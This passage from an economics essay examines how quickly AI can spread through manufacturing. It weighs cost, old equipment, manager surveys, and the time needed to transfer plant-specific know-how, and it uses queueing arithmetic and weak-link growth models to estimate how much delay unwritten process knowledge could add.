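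Falling costs expand automation slowly, because costs must fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise steadily. Sharing the cost across an industry helps much more, since up to 88 per cent of the work could be worth automating if suppliers sold every firm the same system at competitive prices.

However, part of the cost of adapting a system may come from acquiring know-how, since somebody has to show the software what bad flour looks like. One system can serve every bakery if bad flour looks the same everywhere, but not if each baker judges it by how it behaves in a particular oven. The difference between 23 and 88 per cent therefore depends partly on how local the knowledge is. The estimates also predate today's general models, which can interpret many kinds of picture with little or no extra training and should have made adaptation cheaper.

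Old equipment adds to the expense. The OECD points out that sensors to predict breakdowns make sense for a lithography machine in a chip plant, but may cost too much relative to the value of an old spinning machine, which may be cheaper to repair when it breaks. Rajashekarappa, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they interviewed experts for *Bridging the Gap by Analyzing AI Deployment Challenges and Solutions in Manufacturing*, a study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Manufacturers are used to buying a machine and running it for decades, whereas an AI system needs continual monitoring and updating. The experts described four main difficulties: inadequate infrastructure, trouble extending a system beyond its first use, gaps in workers' skills, and no plan for maintaining the AI.

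Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, also expects slow adoption, for reasons that mostly have little to do with process knowledge. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he argues that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and organisations must change a great deal to use it. He expects AI to be able to replace less than 5 per cent of work over the next ten years. His example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95 per cent accurate in 1997, but corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems meant that consumers got little benefit for two decades.

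The example shows that a working technology can fail to spread for commercial reasons. It is a weaker guide to how long the delay will last this time, because AI companies have far more money and customers than Dragon's makers did. Acemoglu's forecast also covers the whole economy, so it isn't an estimate for factories.

### What managers say is stopping them

If money, equipment and approval set the pace, managers should name them as their main obstacles. Surveys on the two sides of the Atlantic give very different answers:

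| Obstacle | US plants, 2021 | EU manufacturers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 43% | 3.9% |
| No use for AI | 28% | 2.0% |
| Lack of AI expertise | 12% | 7.5% |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% | – |
| Regulation or legal consequences | 1% | 4.9% |
| Poor or missing data | – | 5.0% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | – | 4.8% |

The questions weren't the same, so the columns can't be compared line by line. But cost comes first in the United States, while in Europe it comes behind expertise, data, legal worries and incompatible equipment. Hardly any American plant managers mentioned uncertainty about regulation.

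The European percentages are also surprisingly low. About 89 per cent of manufacturers didn't use AI, but the shares giving each reason the OECD reports, including worries about privacy and ethics, add up to only about 35 per cent. Even if no firm gave more than one reason, more than half of all manufacturers didn't use AI and gave none of these reasons. Many had probably never seriously considered it.

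This limits what we can learn about know-how from such surveys. Firms tend to meet obstacles in order, so a manager who decides that AI is too expensive never finds out whether the software could learn what the operators know, or whether the safety engineers would approve it. The firms that have adopted AI have mostly chosen uses that need little local knowledge, often with ready-made software. Fewer than 2 per cent of EU manufacturers had developed their own. As prices fall and more firms try to use AI in production, know-how could become a more common obstacle.

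The OECD's review of research on particular uses of AI gives some support to this. For scheduling jobs, the reported difficulties include old IT systems and the need for quick responses. For tuning a process, they are the high cost of failed experiments, the difficulty of simulating the process accurately, resistance from operators and slow feedback. The difficulties with tuning are much closer to the obstacles we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and tuning is the use of AI that depends most on knowing the process.

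### What a "skills gap" usually means

Reports on industrial AI often blame a lack of skills, but the missing skills are usually in AI, so this is little evidence that unwritten know-how is slowing deployment. The American survey's question was about AI expertise at the plant, and the OECD discusses its European figures alongside the share of manufacturing workers with AI skills, which is below 2 per cent in most EU countries. In a survey of 247 industrial firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which the OECD also cites, 24 per cent lacked AI specialists. The "skill gaps" in the Chalmers interviews are less specific.

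A plant with complete records but nobody who can set up the software has a skills gap in this sense, and it could hire someone or pay a supplier to do the work. A plant with excellent data engineers but no record of why a production line jams has the opposite problem, which its manager might not report as a skills gap.

McElheran and colleagues rely on this distinction in their largest estimate, which assumes that a shortage of AI expertise doesn't mean a plant is bad at manufacturing. As a check, they looked at two groups in which such expertise made no clear difference to AI use: workshops that make small custom batches, and firms with a single plant. In both groups, plants with and without the expertise were about equally productive, as expected if the two kinds of skill are separate.

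Missing process knowledge can still appear in surveys as a different problem. A manager may cite poor data when operators never recorded the causes of faults, cost when engineers would have to spend six months interviewing operators, or a lack of uses for AI when nobody at head office knows which problems operators solve by hand. The surveys therefore can't show that process knowledge is unimportant, and a reported skills gap doesn't show that missing process knowledge is the main problem.

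### How to tell whether know-how is to blame

The most direct test of how much unrecorded know-how delays AI deployment would compare plants that differ only in how well they have recorded it. A company with 40 similar plants could choose 20 at random, pay to document how their operators work, and then introduce the same AI system at all 40 with the same budget. If the documented plants reached routine use six months sooner, unrecorded know-how would be delaying the others by about six months. The company would also have to count any time the documentation added.

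Without an experiment, researchers could compare plants with the same machines, owner and product but different records, for instance because a previous owner left one of them thorough manuals. They could also compare plants that lost several senior operators just before an AI project with plants that lost them just after. In either case, they would need project logs showing what the engineers were waiting for each week.

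Comparisons between industries are much less convincing evidence. Pharmaceutical companies use AI in production more than most manufacturers, and regulators make them document their processes thoroughly, which fits the idea that good records speed up adoption. But these companies are also rich and have plenty of data. Their lead counts against the view that regulation determines how fast AI spreads, though they might have adopted it even faster with less regulation. Refineries are further ahead, despite depending heavily on experienced operators, but they also have thousands of sensors, run day and night, and can make a lot of money from a small improvement.

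McElheran and colleagues' data allow a better comparison because they cover how systematically each plant monitored production and set targets, which partly involves sharing what workers know. Plants that did this more systematically used slightly more AI, after allowing for size, industry, computing equipment and education. These practices were much more weakly linked to AI than to earlier forecasting software. The link with AI might also reflect good management in general, although a plant's earlier productivity didn't predict how much AI it used.

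McElheran and colleagues suggest that older plants lost more because AI made less use of the experience they had built up. Some of that loss could instead come from connecting new software to worn-out machines, since older plants usually have older machines. The researchers controlled for how much equipment each plant had, but not for its age.

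## How much delay unwritten know-how could add overall

Nobody has run the 40-plant experiment, so nobody has measured the delay from missing know-how. Arithmetic can still show how long the delay could be and what it depends on. The numbers of plants, teams and workers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### A thousand plants and a queue for engineers

Suppose a supplier wants to install the same kind of AI system in many plants. It needs *F* months to learn the process for the first time. Learning everything afresh at another plant would take *L* months, but much of what the supplier knows carries over, so it has to learn only the share *s* that is specific to that plant. If there are *N* plants and the supplier has enough specialists to work on *M* of them at once, the last plant is ready after about

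*F + N × s × L ÷ M*

Here *F* and *L* include only the time spent acquiring know-how, not the time spent fitting sensors or getting approval.

Let *L* be 6 months, *s* 0.3, *N* 1,000 and *M* 50. Each plant then takes 1.8 months, the teams need 20 rounds to get through all the plants, and the last plant is ready 36 months after *F*. Most of that time is queuing. The result changes enormously with *s* and *M*:

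| Share specific to each plant (*s*) | 10 plants at once | 50 plants at once | 500 plants at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 0.3 | 15 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 45 years | 9 years | 11 months |

People who agree that one plant's know-how takes six months to learn could still disagree about whether industry as a whole needs weeks or decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn separately, which means a high *s*. People who emphasise that a company can copy a trained model expect a low *s* and a high *M*.

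The evidence on *s* is mixed. AMEC's tuning software reportedly runs on dozens of chip lines, so much of what it learns probably carries over between similar machines. But at the detergent factories, one operator said everybody tuned the machines differently, so *s* could be high even between shifts.

*M* depends on whether engineers or software must do the learning. If engineers must build a simulator of each plant, *M* can't exceed the number of engineering teams. If software can read the logs and question the operators itself, *M* could approach *N*, and the queue would almost disappear.

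*M* can also grow, because people who work on one project can lead the next. If the 50 teams became 100 after a year, they would finish in two years instead of three. If a supplier started with ten teams and doubled the number every year, it would need four years instead of 15. The queue would therefore last for decades only if specialists stayed scarce even though thousands of plants wanted to hire them. Hobler's model shows that this can happen to some extent, since slower movement of workers between firms added eight years to the spread of predictive AI.

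### When some tasks still need people

The formula assumes that AI can eventually learn the job everywhere. If some tasks take much longer to automate, we also need to know how much they would hold back everything else. For example, a car plant that can make unlimited bodies but no more engines than before can't make any more cars.

Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output of many tasks, *Y₁* to *Yₙ*, into total output *Y*. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance, their formula is

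*Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r)^(1/r)*, where *r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily producers can replace one task with more of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which means that if a task's price falls 10 per cent relative to other tasks, its use rises only about 3 per cent relative to theirs. At zero, producers need tasks in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies. Whenever *σ* is below one, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

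Suppose machines could do an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up a share *c* of costs, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

*(1 ÷ (1 − c))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))*

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with *σ* at 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited output of all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise total output by less than a fifth. Even if the work that became unlimited made up 95 per cent of the economy, total output would rise only 3.6-fold.

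Computers are a good example. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting there is nowhere near that much more productive. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. If firms could easily use computing in place of other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

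In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett argues that substitution is much easier, noting that American output fell by only about 9 per cent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers moved online. He thinks *σ* between remote and other work could be as high as 10, in which case automating all remote work would make the economy more than ten times as large. If *σ* were 0.5, the economy would roughly double. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it. Substitution can also become harder as the easy opportunities run out. In one of the comment's examples, *σ* starts above 10 but output stalls at 2.3 times its original level. A low *σ* seems more plausible for factories, because extra scheduling can't replace a missing bearing.

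How long weak links last depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti used an OpenAI model to list essential tasks and estimate when each was automated. By this measure, American businesses have automated about 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. At that rate, people would still be doing half of today's human tasks in 35 years. In a simulation that continues this pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would become explosive by about 2060, unless some tasks always needed people. In a later version that Charles Jones presented to Stanford alumni in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

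We can't tell from these simulations how much delay comes from know-how. The 2 per cent rate reflects everything that has slowed automation, including expensive machines and technology that didn't exist yet. It is also based on a language model's judgement. When Jones and Tonetti halved the rate as a check, they estimated that machines improve at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, down from at least 3.6.

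The past may also be a poor guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that firms would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back, and that AI could make people better at those tasks even where it can't replace them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that *σ* stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blog's author expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, whereas Jones's slower assumptions imply the 2040s or later. They disagree largely about how soon robots will acquire manual skill, and there is still too little evidence on work that depends on touch to settle the question.

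### One task in twenty

Binder thinks a few human tasks would hold back an automated economy much less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects that by then we would probably have found a way to automate the last task too.

This is much more than the 3.6-fold rise from the weak-link formula because Binder assumes that workers can move between tasks. If 1,000 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task has 50. When machines take over 19 of the tasks, the 950 freed workers join the 50 on the last one. It then has 20 times as many workers, so output can rise 20-fold even if producers need every task in fixed proportions. If producers have the flexibility that Jones and Tonetti assume, the two effects multiply, and output could rise about 72-fold.

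Binder's figure is therefore cautious about substitution but very optimistic about skill, because all 950 newcomers have to be as good as the 50 people who already do the job. With fixed proportions, this is how the result depends on them:

| What the 950 freed workers can do | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| All become as good as the original 50 | 20-fold |
| All become half as good | 10.5-fold |
| One in ten becomes as good, and the rest can't do the job | 2.9-fold |
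| None can do the job | None |

The first row is about right if the last task is sweeping the floor, but newcomers have a lot to learn if it is making the hardened steel tools and moulds that other machines use. A toolmaker needs four or five years of instruction and on-the-job training, according to *How to Become a Machinist or Tool and Die Maker*, an archived American careers guide.

Suppose each skilled worker can train two apprentices at a time, training takes four years, and the teachers' own output doesn't suffer. The original 50 skilled workers become 150 after four years and 450 after eight, and everyone has the skill after 12. If each can train only one apprentice at a time, training everyone takes 20 years. There may also be fewer people to learn from if firms have already automated the routine work that novices do, because in Ide's model this leads the best experts to take on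 fewer novices.

Even with two apprentices each, output would double about every two and a half years for the first eight years. That is slower than the yearly doubling Binder calculates, but very fast by historical standards. A skill that people can pass on only slowly would still limit an industrial explosion, but growth would be far faster than today's.

### Whether AI could shorten the training

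AI guidance might help people acquire the scarce skill much sooner. If training took four months instead of four years, the three rounds with two apprentices each would take one year instead of 12.

A cut that large has been made before, without AI. In 1940 the United States was short of 350 lens grinders, who usually trained for five years. AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs* describes how a government programme called Training Within Industry cut the training time to less than four months. The figure comes from the programme's own final report, and some of the reduction may have come from teaching each recruit a narrower job. Still, it suggests that people could learn to do useful work in much less than five years.

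Factories also expanded quickly in those years. Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* reports that the Wright aircraft-engine plant in Paterson, New Jersey, grew from 2,900 workers in 1936 to 18,000 about five years later, doubling roughly every two years. But the total includes workers of every skill level, and one company can hire skilled people away from others, which an entire economy can't do.

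The evidence that AI speeds up training comes from easier jobs. The customer-support agents with an AI assistant learned the job about three times as fast as those without, and Hadrian says it trains factory technicians within a month. Neither result shows that AI can help a former accountant become a toolmaker. If AI did shorten a four-year apprenticeship by the same factor of three, each round would take 16 months, and all 1,000 workers would have the skill after four years. An economy that doubled every year would take slightly more than four years to grow 20-fold, so even this improvement could be enough to keep the skill shortage from mattering much.

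The trainees would also need machines to practise on. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu expect people who lose office work to crowd into physical jobs, where equipment is limited. Their main concern is lower wages, but the shortage of equipment would also slow training, since 950 newcomers can't all practise on 50 lathes at once.

Pay could give an early warning that skill is becoming the main constraint, because workers whose skills are scarce tend to earn more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the median American toolmaker earned $64,050 in May 2025, only 9 per cent more than the median machinist. It expects employment in the two trades to fall by 1 per cent between 2025 and 2035. These figures don't suggest an acute shortage today, though they could change quickly if companies started building far more machinery.

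### Delays that run at the same time

Like the refinery waiting for new valves, a company can often learn a process while it waits for something else. Körding and Marinescu report that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. If the AI needed 12 months to learn the process, the total would be:

*Learning during construction: 26 months, so know-how adds nothing.*
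*Learning after construction: 26 + 12 = 38 months, so know-how adds a year.*

The first line is realistic if the company already runs a similar plant, where it can question operators and study logs. The company can't learn some things until the new plant exists, such as how that plant's pumps behave in winter. If such things made up 30 per cent of the learning, know-how would add three to four months.

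The same reasoning applies to the queue. In the first example, the 50 teams could handle about 333 plants a year. If equipment suppliers could refit only 200 a year, refitting all 1,000 plants would take five years, and the teams would spend much of that time waiting for the next refit. Know-how would add less than two months, because the teams would have only the last few plants left to finish. But if suppliers could refit all 1,000 plants in a year, the teams would need about two more years to finish.

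Missing know-how may matter more as other obstacles disappear. If a government paid for new machinery everywhere at once, it might have too few people who could teach the AI to run it. But a government that could afford all those machines could probably also afford to train more teams to teach the AI.

Approval can also overlap with learning. The six-month advisory period at Yokkaichi gave staff evidence that the system was safe and gave engineers a chance to find its remaining errors.

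### How long a delay would have to be

People who expect a gradual transition usually expect it to take a long time. According to Conversable Economist, Jones expects only modest effects on growth for a decade or two. Jones himself compares changes that take 30 years with changes that take five, and recommends using the intervening years to prepare. How much of that time would have to come from unwritten know-how for the argument to rely on it?

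An added delay of less than two years, after allowing for overlaps, would be too short to count as significant. It is shorter than the average time to build a large factory and less than half the time it takes to train a toolmaker. Binder calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

A delay of three to five years would help a government that was already preparing, which could use the time to retrain one group of workers, or to pass a law and start enforcing it. But the delay is much shorter than the decades factories would take to absorb AI in a gradual transition, so the case for expecting one would still have to depend mainly on money, equipment and regulation.

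A delay of ten years or more would support the argument even if other causes added little. In the example with 1,000 plants and 50 teams, the queue lasts ten years only if every plant has to learn everything from scratch and the number of teams never grows. If 70 per cent of the know-how carries over, the queue lasts that long only if there are 15 teams or fewer instead of 50.

These thresholds apply to adjustment within a country. Much shorter delays could matter between rival countries. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. A country whose factories took two years longer to teach their AI systems could fall dangerously far behind, even though the delay gave its workers hardly any more time to adjust.

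The source of the delay matters as well as its length. If AI needed ten years to learn a process for the first time but could then copy it everywhere within months, workers might see little change for a decade and then lose their jobs at about the same time. If the ten years came instead from plants waiting their turn to adopt AI, some plants would change early, and everyone else could learn from what happened there.
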